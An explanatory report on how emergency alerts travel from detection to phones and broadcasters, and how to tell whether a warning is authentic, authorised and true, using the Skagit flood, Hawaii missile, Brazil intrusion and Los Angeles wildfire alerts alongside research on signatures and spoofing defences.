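# Verifying automated emergency instructions when the issuing system may be compromised

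## How an emergency instruction travels from detection to the public

Governments use public warning systems to tell people about an immediate danger and what to do about it, such as leave, take shelter or stay off the roads. Most rich countries send these instructions to mobile phones, radio and television at once, and computers do much of the work between the official who decides on a warning and the person who reads it. People are expected to act on the instruction before they can check it. That is reasonable as long as the issuing system works, meaning the people, software, credentials and models that together decide on a warning and send it. But intruders have aired fake alerts through real broadcasting equipment, and in 2018 an employee in Hawaii sent a false missile alert through the genuine state system. Both are cases of "compromise", which means any state in which an issuing system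 sends, alters or withholds warnings contrary to the facts or to its legitimate operators' intentions, whether through attack, error or a fault in a model.

A warning can be compromised at any point on its route. The December 2025 flood in Skagit County, Washington, is a good case for tracing that route because the county published its notices day by day.

### From the river gauge to the order

River gauges measure the water's height automatically. Forecasters feed those readings and the expected rainfall into a river model, which predicts the crest, the highest level the water will reach. The National Weather Service issued a flood watch on 5 December, and Skagit County (2025) announced an emergency declaration three days later. On 9 December, according to Skagit County, the forecast crest at the town of Concrete was 40.65 feet, compared with 38.93 feet in the major flood of 2021. By five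 the next morning the forecast had risen to 47.62 feet, and the county told everyone in the 100-year floodplain (land with a one per cent chance of flooding in any year) to be ready for an evacuation notice within 24 hours. The county issued the notice the same day, declaring "Level Three - Go" for the whole floodplain, with a forecast at Concrete of 46.13 feet.

The river crested at 41.1 feet, a historic flood but five feet below the forecast that accompanied the order and less than half a foot above the forecast from the day before. The pattern was the same downstream at Mount Vernon.

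Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with these numbers. Forecasts move like this when a storm's track and rainfall are uncertain. But a broken gauge, a corrupted rainfall feed or a manipulated model could also produce an overnight jump of seven feet, and the official who has to act on the figure usually cannot recalculate it. The opposite failure is harder to notice, because when a gauge sticks at a low reading, officials see no reason to order anything.

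The decision belongs to an alerting authority, a body legally entitled to issue public warnings. This body varies from place to place, and in Skagit it was the county. KSL's *Hurricane police issue evacuation orders due to flooding* reports that the city police department issued the notice when a flash flood hit Hurricane, Utah, in October 2026. A compromise at this step may be as simple as a tired person choosing the wrong zone or waiting too long, or it may be a decision aid that recommends the wrong action to someone who has no time to question it.

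### Writing the message

The county told residents around Sedro and Burlington to "GO for Immediate Evacuation" in one alert reproduced in Anacortes Now's *Skagit Flooding Updates* (2025). In a little over 300 characters, the alert named the rivers, warned that high water might have closed roads, told people to head for high ground and gave a web page. Alerts to American phones are limited to 360 characters, which is enough for the hazard, the place, the action and the sender, but almost none of the reasoning behind them.

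Short alert texts are easy to get wrong. On the evening of 9 December, the sheriff of neighbouring Snohomish County sent phones an alert about Ebey Island, which My Everett News' *Ebey Island Evacuation Ordered* (2025) printed in full. Floodwater would overtop the dikes "by midday Wednesday", and an evacuation order was "expected 1 pm" that Wednesday. The alert was genuine, but read literally, it meant the order would come after the flooding had started. Other failures at this step include a misdrawn area on the map, a test template sent as a live warning, and a text that someone with access to the software has changed.

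### The gateway

In the United States, a finished message normally goes to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), an internet gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). To gain access, an authority must sign an agreement with FEMA and buy approved software from a commercial vendor. FEMA issues a digital certificate that identifies the authority's software to the gateway, then sets permissions that limit the authority to its own geographical area.

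The message travels in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international standard that divides a warning into labelled, machine-readable fields for the event, its urgency, the area as map coordinates, the expiry time and the instruction. Using a single format allows one submission to feed every channel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), the IPAWS gateway authenticates the sender and checks that the message conforms to CAP. IPAWS then passes the message on to broadcasters, phone networks, weather radio and internet services.

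Neither check involves the river itself. Someone with an authority's stolen credentials can pass both, at least for the area and alert types that FEMA has approved for that authority, and so can an honest official who is mistaken. An alert may also never go out, because the gateway is down or because the people who know of the danger have no access to it. The same Congressional Research Service report cites a 2020 finding by federal auditors that local authorities with IPAWS access covered only 70% of the country's population. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask the state to send the alert, which takes time.

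### Radio and television

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) carries warnings over radio, television, cable and satellite. In *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order and set of proposals, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and mobile carriers, estimates that the EAS has about 25,800 participants.

A warning can reach a station in two ways. The older way is a relay. Equipment at each station monitors certain other stations and decodes the bursts of sound in an alert that give the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. If the area matches the station's programmed codes, the equipment rebroadcasts the alert for the next stations to pick up, forming what engineers call a daisy chain. A national alert would start at 77 stations that have direct links to FEMA and together reach over 90% of the population, according to the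 Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). In the newer way, stations download the CAP version directly from IPAWS over the internet, and they must use that version when it is available. Stations must also carry national alerts, but they can choose whether to pass on a county's evacuation order, and most do.

The relay remains in use because it still works when the internet and phone networks are down. But nothing in the tones proves who made them, so a false alert that gets into one station can spread to others. In late 2025, intruders took control of poorly secured equipment at several radio stations and broadcast alert tones along with a song containing racial slurs. The FCC also lists older cases, including a hoax about a zombie attack and a false "radiological hazard" alert to cable subscribers. An attacker who breaks in this way needs nothing from the alerting authority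 or IPAWS, and could use the same access to block a real alert. Neglect also raises that risk. In the 2023 nationwide test, about 23% of EAS units ran outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates.

### Phones

To send a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA), IPAWS passes the CAP message to the mobile carriers that have chosen to take part. Most of them use cell broadcast, in which a phone mast sends one message to every phone in its area at once, so there is no list of numbers and nobody has to sign up. The FCC requires carriers to cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, with exceptions for older networks and handsets and for phones with location services switched off. Carriers differ in how often they repeat a message. In 2021 AT&T told the FCC that it repeated messages every 60 seconds, while Verizon said it repeated them only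 once, after a minute. People can turn off local alerts but not national ones.

The Skagit order was probably sent this way, among others. The Samish Indian Nation's *Flooding Emergency Information* reproduced a county alert labeled "Public safety message", which is the name of one class of WEA. NL-Alert in the Netherlands, FR-Alert in France, DE-Alert in Germany and Emergency Alerts in the United Kingdom are also based on cell broadcast.

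A phone cannot check where a broadcast warning came from. Bitsikas and Pöpper (2022), in *You have been warned*, tested this on a laboratory 5G network with five smartphones from different manufacturers. The phones displayed forged warnings exactly as they would real ones. These forgeries are spoofed alerts in the strict sense, because they imitate official messages without passing through the issuing system. The researchers also stopped phones from receiving legitimate warnings, and they reported the flaws to the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, in February 2022.

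As of June 2026, the FCC knew of no successful attack of this kind on WEA outside the laboratory, and it took that as a reason not to impose new security rules on carriers for now. The inference is fair for forged alerts, because they sound loudly on phones throughout the area. It is weaker for suppressed alerts, because people whose phones stay silent have nothing to report, and a blocked alert is hard to tell afterwards from poor coverage or a phone left in another room.

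### Where people still decide

In a flood, detection and delivery are mostly automated, and people make the decisions in between. Gauges and models run automatically, though a forecaster reviews their output. Officials then decide whether to order an evacuation and write the alert, and emergency offices have begun to use AI tools in these two steps. Once someone sends the alert, it passes mostly through automated equipment, including the gateway that checks it, the decoders at broadcast stations, the phone masts and the phones themselves. Broadcast equipment can insert an alert into a programme with no one at the controls, and stations may let weather-radio warnings interrupt programmes in the same way. For earthquakes, the US Geological Survey's ShakeAlert system uses seismic sensors to send warnings to phones without human review, because the shaking would arrive before a person could respond.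 For most hazards, then, the last human judgement comes before the message enters the gateway, and a mistake missed at that point can reach every phone in a county before anyone else has read it.

### Counting false alarms and missed warnings

Even a system that nobody has attacked will be wrong some of the time. A false alarm is a warning that no hazard follows. A missed warning is a hazard that arrives without one. The false alarm ratio is the share of issued warnings that no hazard follows. Take an invented county with 1,000 days of heavy rain on record:

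| | Flood followed | No flood followed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning issued | 8 | 12 |
| No warning issued | 2 | 978 |

The county issued 20 warnings and no flood followed 12 of them, so its false alarm ratio is 12/20, or 60%. It missed 2 floods out of 10. (The false alarm *rate* is instead the share of all days without a flood that had a false alarm, here 12/990, or about 1.2%.) If the county had waited for stronger evidence and issued only 10 warnings, 6 of them followed by floods, the ratio would have fallen to 40%, but the county would have missed 4 floods out of 10. With the same forecasts, fewer false alarms generally mean more missed floods. A compromise can increase either kind of error without reducing the other. A forged warning on a day without a flood adds a false alarm to the top right-hand cell, and suppressing a correct warning moves a flood from the top row to the bottom.

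Real events do not always fit in one cell. The Skagit order counts as a hit because the river flooded the valley. But Northwest News Network (2025) reported that about 78,000 people in the county's floodplain were under evacuation advisories, and in Mount Vernon the flood wall was still holding on the Friday after the river had crested. A family behind that wall could leave, return to a dry house and remember the order as a false alarm.

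### The recipient's position

The family had notices for most of a week, but homeowners in Hurricane, Utah, said they had just minutes between the evacuation alert and the flood, according to an October 2026 report on Cedar News. The water damaged more than 100 homes and recreational vehicles (Thurgood, 2026, *Hurricane declares a local emergency after flooding damages over 100 homes*). With so little warning, spending ten minutes checking an alert may use up all the time people have to leave.

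Obeying an evacuation order can also be dangerous, because it puts people on the road in bad weather. The Skagit notices themselves told drivers to keep off dikes and flooded roads. A false order, or a real one drawn around the wrong area, could send people towards the water. Recipients can be harmed by following a false instruction or by doubting a true one, and the two look alike to them because they see only a few lines of text, not the gauge, forecast model, official or login that produced them.

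Later messages do not always show whether an earlier alert was correct. The City of Burlington (2025) told all residents to leave on Friday 12 December, as floodwater entered neighbourhoods, and then partly lifted the order for the area west of the railway. Such changes are ordinary in a flood, but a false alert and its correction would look the same to residents. The county's alerts offered a web page for more information, and checking it can confirm that the county is giving the same instruction in two places. But because the page belongs to the county that sent the alert, an error in the forecast or in the county's own decision would make both the alert and the page wrong.

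## The difference between an authentic, an authorised and a true warning

People who ask whether a warning like the Skagit order is "real" may be asking where it came from, who decided to send it, or whether the danger exists. A warning can pass one of these tests and fail another.

A warning is *authentic* if it came from the system it names and nobody altered it on the way. It is *authorised* if a person or process entitled to send it decided to send it. It is *true* if the danger it describes exists and its instruction fits that danger.

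A danger is a real prospect of harm, so a warning can be true even if the harm never arrives. The Mount Vernon family that came home to a dry house had received a true warning, because the river was in flood on the other side of the wall. The false alarm ratio is therefore only a rough guide to how many warnings were false in this sense. The instruction can also be wrong when the danger is real. The Ebey Island alert described a real flood, but it put the evacuation order after the water's arrival.

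### Hawaii: a false alert from the genuine system

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried an alert that began "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII", told people to seek immediate shelter and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". There was no missile. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) ruled out hacking the same day and blamed human error. The FCC investigated. Seventeen days after the alert, *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented by FCC lawyer James Wiley (2018), gave the commissioners a minute-by-minute account.

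The agency had spent the previous year practising for a missile attack. Each drill began with a mock call from US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, and ended with a test message that was supposed to go no further than FEMA's gateway. Staff regularly ran these drills without telling the warning officers in advance. That morning the night shift completed one without trouble, and its supervisor decided to run another at the eight o'clock shift change because a handover would be a hard time to respond. The supervisor mentioned the plan to the incoming day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the officers going off duty and so was not in place to oversee those coming on.

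At 8:05 the night supervisor rang the day shift and played a recording. It opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the drill script required. In between was the wording of a live missile alert, including "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. The others understood it was an exercise, but the officer at the alerting terminal wrote afterwards that he had heard "this is not a drill" and not "exercise". At 8:07 he picked the live missile template from a menu that mixed live and test templates, then clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The same prompt appeared before tests, and it did not show him the text again.

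From there the equipment worked as designed. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony for the FCC, McGinnis (2018) told senators that the four nationwide carriers transmitted the alert within seconds, as did most broadcasters. Neither carriers nor stations had any discretion to question it. The stations that did not relay the alert had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, and McGinnis understood that they would do so in future. Automatic forwarding is defensible for a missile, which leaves a station no time to make enquiries, but it removes one of the few points after the gateway where a person might hesitate.

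### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency knew about the mistake almost at once. The sender's phone sounded at 8:08. A minute later the agency's director told the governor that the alert was false, and at 8:10 the director spoke to Pacific Command, which already knew that nobody had launched a missile. Staff cancelled the alert at 8:12, but a cancellation only stops equipment from repeating a message. It does not remove the alert from phones that have already displayed it or send an all-clear. The state's inquiry found that the officer who sent the alert "just sat there and didn't respond" when told to cancel it, according to an Associated Press account in South Carolina Public Radio's *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent*. Another employee had to step in.

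Staff then rang county offices and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines. They posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. Governor David Ige shared it at 8:24 and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. Staff did not meet to discuss a correction through the alerting systems until 8:27. They chose a category called a Civil Emergency Message and rang FEMA at 8:30. They got through on the second attempt, and FEMA agreed after 45 seconds. At 8:31 a manager logged in to write one version for phones and another for broadcasters. Both went out at 8:45.

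Twenty of the 38 minutes passed before anyone met to plan a correction by alert. Staff then spent about four minutes choosing the category and consulting FEMA, and fourteen writing and sending two short messages. Getting federal permission took very little of the time. The larger problem was that the agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had a missile warning ready in a menu but no correction prepared. The FCC concluded in its April 2018 *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

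### Whether the Hawaii sender was authorised

The Hawaii alert was false but authentic, since the state's own software sent it and it arrived unaltered. Whether it was authorised depends on what the officer believed when he sent it. If he had known that this was a drill and had picked the wrong line in the menu, nobody would have decided to warn Hawaii of a missile, and the alert would have been unauthorised even though an entitled person sent it. Wiley was cautious about what the officer believed because he had refused to speak to the FCC, though Wiley noted that the officer had correctly remembered the phrase "this is not a drill". By April the FCC was no longer cautious. Its final report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quoted in *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, stated that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real".

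If that finding is right, the alert was authorised. Sending missile alerts was part of the officer's job, and no rule required him to ask a colleague or a supervisor first. It is more useful to keep "authorised" separate from "true", although arguably he was entitled to act only on a real call from Pacific Command, and there had been no such call. If an official's authority lapsed whenever the facts behind a decision turned out to be wrong, the two words would mean the same thing, and an official who relied on a faulty river gauge would also have acted without authority. Keeping them separate has an awkward result, because it means one person was acting within the rules for live alerts when he told a whole state that a missile was coming. The agency changed those rules within weeks to require two officers for every alert.

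The FCC also advised agencies to keep the words "This is not a drill" out of their exercises, as KALW reported in *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). That should help staff, who can then treat the phrase as a sign of a real event, but it doesn't help the public, because anyone forging an alert can include the phrase.

### Brazil: intruders in the genuine system

The Brazilian alerts of June 2026 also came from a genuine government platform, but apparently no one authorised to use it had decided to send them. Late on Friday 19 June and early the next morning, phones in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Brasília and other cities received "extreme alerts" from Defesa Civil, the civil defence service. These alerts sound even on a silenced phone and interrupt whatever is on the screen. Some carried the single word "misantropia" (hatred of humanity) or a variant spelling. Another announced an alien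 attack.

Wolnei Wolff, the national secretary for civil defence, counted nine alerts sent by cell broadcast and one through an older system that texts registered phones, according to Moraes's *Entenda ponto a ponto a suposta invasão no sistema nacional* (2026). Civil Defence put the number of recipients at about 30 million across seven states and the Federal District, IstoÉ reported in *Alertas Falsos Defesa Civil* (2026). That figure can only be an estimate, because cell broadcast uses no list of recipients. Officials took the platform offline at about 1:30 on Saturday morning. The Paraná government, in its *Nota oficial* (2026), blamed a remote command from someone outside the national civil defence system.

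Early reports disagreed about whose access the intruder had used. On the Saturday, the headline of Brasil 247's *Governo identifica 10 alertas após possível invasão hacker* (2026) placed the origin in Paraná, a southern state whose capital, Curitiba, had received one of the alerts. Two days later, Correio Braziliense's *Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (2026) described a document, sent by the national civil defence secretariat to the federal police, that pointed to Pará, a state at the other end of the country. One Pará officer's account had sent an alert to Rio at 23:41 and another to Curitiba at 23:45, and a second officer's account had sent the rest between 1:20 and 1:23.

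The Pará version is better supported because it rests on named accounts and sending times. However, it is evidence the secretariat gave the police, not a police finding, and the investigation was still open on 25 June. It was also unclear how the intruder had got the passwords. Matheus Puppe, a doctoral researcher in digital law, told Correio Braziliense that this was essentially social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access. According to Bahia Notícias' *Governo do Brasil reformula sistema de alertas da Defesa Civil*, the government was guarding against passwords that had leaked onto hidden parts of the internet.

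The secretariat's document also described a fault unrelated to passwords, which apparently let accounts send alerts to places their owners had no permission to warn. An officer in Pará has no authority to warn Rio, so the Rio alert would have been unauthorised even if that officer had sent it personally.

By the definition above, the alerts were nonetheless authentic. They named Defesa Civil and came from its platform, so a recipient able to check their origin would have been reassured. They were not true, since no aliens had arrived and a single word describes no danger that anyone could act on. The strangeness of the messages probably limited the harm. Moraes found fright, confusion and humour on social media, but people would have been much less likely to laugh at an order to leave home because of a flood.

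The sending times also suggest that officials could have prevented most of the false alerts by closing the platform after the first two. It stayed open for the 95 minutes between the Curitiba alert and the second burst. If the secretariat's document covers all ten messages, eight of them went out in the last three minutes. Officials closed the platform within ten minutes of that burst.

A shutdown also blocks true warnings, and the platform came back in stages. On Sunday 21 June it reopened for the national disaster centre alone, and the states had to ask the centre to send alerts for them. By Thursday 25 June the ministry in charge had blocked all access from outside its own network and added a second login step, a code sent to the user's phone. It expected to have a private network for the states running that day, which was the earliest they could have regained direct access. Until then,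 a state officer was in much the same position as an American county official without access to FEMA's gateway.

### Los Angeles: true near the fire and false elsewhere

On 9 January 2025, while several large wildfires were burning, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for residents near a new one, the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge. The warning went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million people, so it was right for only some of those who received it. Congressman Robert Garcia's office later traced the error to the alerting software. An official had drawn the correct area on the map, but the outline did not reach FEMA's gateway, probably because of a network fault.

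The wording made this worse, because the alert referred to an evacuation warning "in your area" without naming the fire or a neighbourhood. "Your area" means wherever the reader is, so the message was true in the hills beside the fire and false in Long Beach, on the far side of the county. If the alert had named the neighbourhoods at risk, it would have been true wherever people read it, though irrelevant to most of them.

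The alert was also authorised only in the few neighbourhoods the official had decided to warn. Whether it was authentic depends on where the issuing system ends, because the area changed somewhere between the official's screen and the gateway. If the software counts as part of the issuing system, as it does here, the fault happened inside that system and the alert was authentic everywhere. In practice, a check for tampering after the alert left the county's software would have found nothing wrong, because the wrong area was already attached.

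The carriers could not have noticed either. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) told a House subcommittee, as head of the FCC's public safety bureau, that carriers generally sent phone alerts to entire counties when the alerts began in 2012. Later rules made carriers match a smaller area, but they can match only the area they receive, and some dangers do cover a whole county. Fowlkes expected precise targeting to make people take alerts more seriously and switch them off less often. An alert that reaches millions of people outside the danger area puts that benefit at risk.

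### Dubai: withdrawn before anyone explained it

On 26 June 2026, an alert in Dubai warned of a missile threat. The authorities quickly withdrew it, and the cause was not public at first.

Several different events could produce that sequence. A sensor or an analyst might report a missile that does not exist, and an official entitled to issue warnings might pass the report on in good faith, as in Hawaii. Someone might send a test message as a live one, in which case nobody decided to issue a warning. An intruder might send the warning through the real system. The missile might also be real but fall short, in which case the warning was true when it went out and the withdrawal was an ordinary all-clear. Without evidence, there is no point in guessing which of these happened in Dubai.

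The withdrawal of an alert is, by itself, decent evidence that whoever controls the channel now believes there is no danger. It is weaker evidence that the alert was a mistake, and almost no evidence of who sent the alert. The withdrawal may also come by the same route as the alert, in which case an intruder who can send one can probably send the other.

The cause of a false alert matters most for deciding how far to trust the next one. If an operator made a mistake, the next warning deserves about as much trust as warnings did before, but if an intruder got in, it deserves less until someone has shut the intruder out. Hawaii's agency was able to rule out hacking within the day, but people who receive only an alert and a withdrawal cannot tell which of the two happened.

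### A true warning from someone with no right to send it

The opposite combination, an alert that is authentic and true but unauthorised, is harder to judge. Suppose an engineer at a dam sees water coming through the wall at night. Nobody answers at the county's emergency office, but the engineer once worked there and still has a working login. The engineer uses it to send an accurate order to leave the valley.

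The emergency did not give the engineer the right to send the warning. A court might well excuse the act afterwards, but that would not mean the engineer had been entitled to do it. No gateway could apply a rule that anybody may send a warning so long as it is true, because a gateway has no information about the dam's condition.

The right response to the alert depends on who is deciding. People in the valley should leave, because the water is just as dangerous whatever the engineer's employment status. The people who run the gateway should still want a system that would have refused the login, because a system that accepts it will also accept the intruder in Brazil. In this example, refusing the login could lead to deaths. The better remedy is to give more of the people who see dangers first a legitimate way to send a warning, or a quick way to reach someone who can. This need is realistic,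 since there are gaps in American local authorities' access to the gateway.

The county could make the worst mistake a few minutes later, when it discovers that an outsider has used its system. Its natural reaction would be to tell everyone to ignore the alert. That correction would be authentic, authorised and false, and it would send people back below a failing dam. An unauthorised warning is a good reason to close the account and check the dam, but it doesn't justify announcing that people are safe. Hawaii's agency could safely say there was no missile because Pacific Command knew that there had been no launch. Knowing only that an officer had misheard a recording would not have been enough.

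### Which check would have caught each alert

A check on origin alone would have passed the alerts in Hawaii, Brazil and Los Angeles. It would catch spoofed alerts, such as those Bitsikas and Pöpper displayed on phones in their laboratory.

McGinnis argued that a second officer's approval would have been enough to stop the false missile alert in Hawaii, because only the sender thought the missile was real. But that would have worked only if the second officer had heard the recording correctly. A call back to Pacific Command would have worked even if everyone in the room had misheard, because it would have checked whether the threat was real.

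In Brazil, a code sent to the real officer's phone should have stopped an intruder who had only a password. A working territorial limit would have blocked the alerts to Rio and Curitiba even if nobody knew the passwords had leaked, but it would have let through a false alert aimed at Pará itself. In Los Angeles, the software could have shown the official the area that the gateway had actually received and its population of ten million, which would have been hard to overlook in a warning about one fire.

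| Case | Authentic | Authorised | True | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Yes | Yes, on the FCC's finding that the officer believed in the missile | No | Second officer's approval, or a call back to Pacific Command |
| Brazil, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | Second login step, or a territorial limit for alerts outside Pará |
| Los Angeles County, near the fire, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed |
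| Los Angeles County, elsewhere, January 2025 | Yes | No | No | Display of the final area and its population before sending |
| Dubai, June 2026 | Not public at first | Not public at first | Not public at first | Depends on the cause |
| Forged alerts in the laboratory | No | No | No | Phones able to check a message's origin |
| Engineer at the dam (invented) | Yes | No | Yes | Closing old accounts would have blocked it, at the valley's expense |

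## Digital signatures and the withdrawal of a sender's access

Engineers usually verify where a message came from with a digital signature, an attached code that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone with the matching public key can check. American broadcasters already receive signed alerts over the internet, but the older relay between stations and the final transmission from a cell tower to a phone carry no signatures.

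### How software signs and checks an alert

The sender has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives out. When an official presses send, the software runs the alert through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing "north" to "south" produces a completely different fingerprint. The software combines the fingerprint with the private key to make a signature, which it attaches to the alert.

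The receiving equipment recomputes the fingerprint from the text it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. The check fails if anyone changed the text on the way or signed it with a different key.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows why the private key matters. Suppose the fingerprint is 4, the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The sender raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, which is the signature. The receiver raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. A forger who alters the alert so that its fingerprint becomes 5 needs a new signature, and without the private key can only search for one. The search takes moments with numbers this small, but a 2,048-bit key replaces 33 with a number about 617 digits long.

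The receiver also has to know that a public key belongs to the county and not to the forger. A certificate, which is a file in which a trusted body vouches for who owns a key, provides this assurance. According to the FCC, IPAWS keeps the public keys of all the authorities that send alerts through it and signs every alert it passes on. Broadcasters' equipment holds the certificate for IPAWS. A station that checks a county's evacuation order is therefore checking FEMA's signature and relying on the gateway to have checked the county's. This spares each station from keeping up-to-date certificates for more than 2,000 authorities, but it makes the gateway's own private key an extremely valuable target for theft.

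### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature is strong evidence that the holder of a particular private key signed that exact text. It helps to show that a warning is authentic, but not that it is authorised or true. In Brazil, where the intruder apparently worked through real officers' accounts, a signing platform would have signed the alien attack alert like any other. The signature looks the same whether the key is held by a county official, a software company's server or an AI system working for either of them.

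Someone could also record last year's evacuation order and send it again, because its signature is still mathematically valid. Engineers call this a replay attack. Senders can guard against it by including the date in the signed text, provided the receiver checks it. The codes in the older broadcast alerts leave out the year, and the FCC has asked whether a signature could cover the year anyway. It has also asked whether an attacker could still change the spoken part of an alert if the signature covered only the codes in front of it.

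### Where the American chain has signatures

| Link | Signature | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting authority to IPAWS | Required | IPAWS checks it with the authority's public key |
| IPAWS to broadcasters, over the internet | Always present | The station must reject the alert if the signature is invalid |
| Other internet feeds to broadcasters, such as state systems | Optional | The station may air an alert that has no signature |
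| Station to station, by audio tones | None | The equipment reads the event and area codes and relays the alert |
| Mast to phone | None | The phone displays the alert |

The third row has a gap because a station must refuse an alert with a bad signature but may air one with no signature. A forger who cannot make a valid signature therefore does better to send the alert unsigned, though the forger would still have to get it into a feed that the station's equipment accepts. The FCC left this gap deliberately in 2018 because many state and local authorities did not yet use IPAWS or sign their alerts.

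### Forged alerts on phones

Phones accept unsigned warnings because the designers of the mobile standards wanted warnings to reach as many people as possible. Warnings travel in a mast's general broadcasts, which a phone receives before it and the network have proved their identities to each other. This allows a phone to receive warnings even if it has no SIM card or cannot register with the local network.

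In *Securing the Wireless Emergency Alerts System*, a republished version of their 2019 conference paper, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed how this weakens security. They forged the one class of American alert that users could not switch off, then called a Presidential Alert, and displayed it on phones from several manufacturers inside a shielded enclosure. Their simulation of a 50,000-seat football stadium suggested that forged alerts could reach nearly every section. That estimate rests on signal measurements and modelling, since a live trial would have been illegal and dangerous. The researchers reported their findings to FEMA, the FCC, the carriers and the phone makers in January 2019, before they published.

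They also tested a remedy in which they stored a public key on a SIM card and had the phone display only alerts with a valid signature. The signature and a time stamp added 68 bytes to each message, a modest amount now that American alerts can run to 360 characters. The carrier signs the alert in their design, so a valid signature would show that the carrier sent the message, but checking the county would still be up to the carrier and IPAWS.

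The difficulty is getting the right keys onto every phone and keeping them up to date. Lee and colleagues warned that a defence which stops people from receiving valid alerts could be more dangerous than the weakness it repairs. Bitsikas and Pöpper worked through the possible combinations for a phone that is travelling outside its home network:

| Network signs its alerts | Phone insists on a valid signature | Forged alert can appear | Real alert can be suppressed | Phone may reject a real alert |
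|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The first row is the present arrangement. In the second, a tourist's phone accepts only signed warnings in a country whose network doesn't sign them, so it discards a real tsunami warning. It would also discard the warning if the network signed it but the phone lacked the right key. The last row is the goal, but it requires every network a phone might visit to sign its warnings, and every phone to hold a current key for each network.

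Signatures don't prevent suppression in any of the four rows, because a phone can use them to reject a bad message but not to detect that a good one is missing. Bitsikas and Pöpper thought it might be more effective to protect all the basic broadcasts by which a mast identifies itself, so that an impostor could not pose as one. Nobody had measured the overhead of doing this on a real 5G network. Bitsikas and Pöpper also suggested that phones could send the network a fingerprint of each warning they receive, so that the network could spot warnings it had never sent. A lack of fingerprints from an area after a real alert might also indicate suppression, provided the phones there could still report.

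### Comparing an alert with neighbouring masts

A phone can look for signs of forgery without any keys. The scheme in *From Spoofing to Trust* (Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou, 2026) relies on the fact that a real warning normally goes out from several masts, often belonging to different carriers, while a forged one usually comes from a single transmitter. A phone that receives an alert stores a fingerprint of it and briefly listens to the neighbouring masts. It marks the alert as verified if enough of them are broadcasting the same one, and as unverified if they are silent.

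The researchers, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and the Lebanese University, built this into open-source software that imitates a phone, because commercial phones give outsiders little control over how they handle alerts. The method worked as intended in the laboratory, but that doesn't show how often it would be right in a city or a mountain valley.

The comparison should catch a forger using a single transmitter among working masts. It would miss one who sent the same message from several transmitters. It would also have marked the false Hawaii missile alert as verified, because the genuine system sent that alert to masts across the state. It would not help against suppression of real alerts, since the phone starts comparing only after an alert arrives.

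Wrongly flagging a real alert is the more worrying failure. Abou Hasna and colleagues found that a phone with no other mast in range marked every alert as unverified. Phones in remote places are always in this position, and phones in a town can be too when a fire or flood knocks out most of its masts. A phone could also wrongly flag an alert for a single canyon if only one mast sends it and the neighbouring masts, which serve people outside the danger area, rightly don't. The same could happen if a carrier repeats a message only once and stops broadcasting it before the phone listens.

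Message numbering could also cause trouble. The FCC found that American carriers give the same alert different identification numbers, which is one reason some people receive duplicates. A phone that included those numbers in its fingerprint would treat the same alert from two carriers as two different alerts. Comparing only the text would avoid this, as would the FCC's proposal to give each alert a universal number. The FCC also proposed that carriers repeat alerts every minute, which would give phones more time to find a match. It made both proposals for other reasons.

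The balance of errors also depends on how rare forgeries are. Suppose a region sends 1,000 real alerts for every forged one, and 2% of the real ones reach a given phone from only one mast. That phone would mark 20 real alerts as unverified for each forgery it caught. The FCC knew of no actual forgery as of June 2026, so as far as it knew, every such mark up to then would have been a mistake. For now, a phone should show the alert immediately and treat the comparison as extra information. Holding back an unmatched alert would do the most harm where a disaster had already damaged the network.

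### The 2013 zombie alert and the password rules

Intruders have repeatedly attacked broadcasters. In February 2013, television stations in Montana and elsewhere had their programmes interrupted by an alert that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. The intruders had got into the stations' own alert equipment over the internet, and some of it still had the manufacturer's default password.

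Digital signatures would have been of limited use against the zombie alert and the radio hijackings of late 2025. The intruders created the zombie alert on equipment that the station trusted, so the station had no outside message to check. If that equipment had held a signing key, it would probably have signed the false alert. In the radio hijackings, the intruders put their audio into the signal through other poorly secured equipment. A signature requirement would not have kept that audio from the stations' own listeners, but it could have stopped other stations from relaying the alert tones.

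Stations therefore need to keep intruders out of their equipment whether or not alerts carry signatures, and the FCC dealt with that first. Its order FCC 26-38, adopted in June 2026, has three requirements, which cover the alert equipment, the link between studio and transmitter, and any remotely managed equipment that can put material on air.

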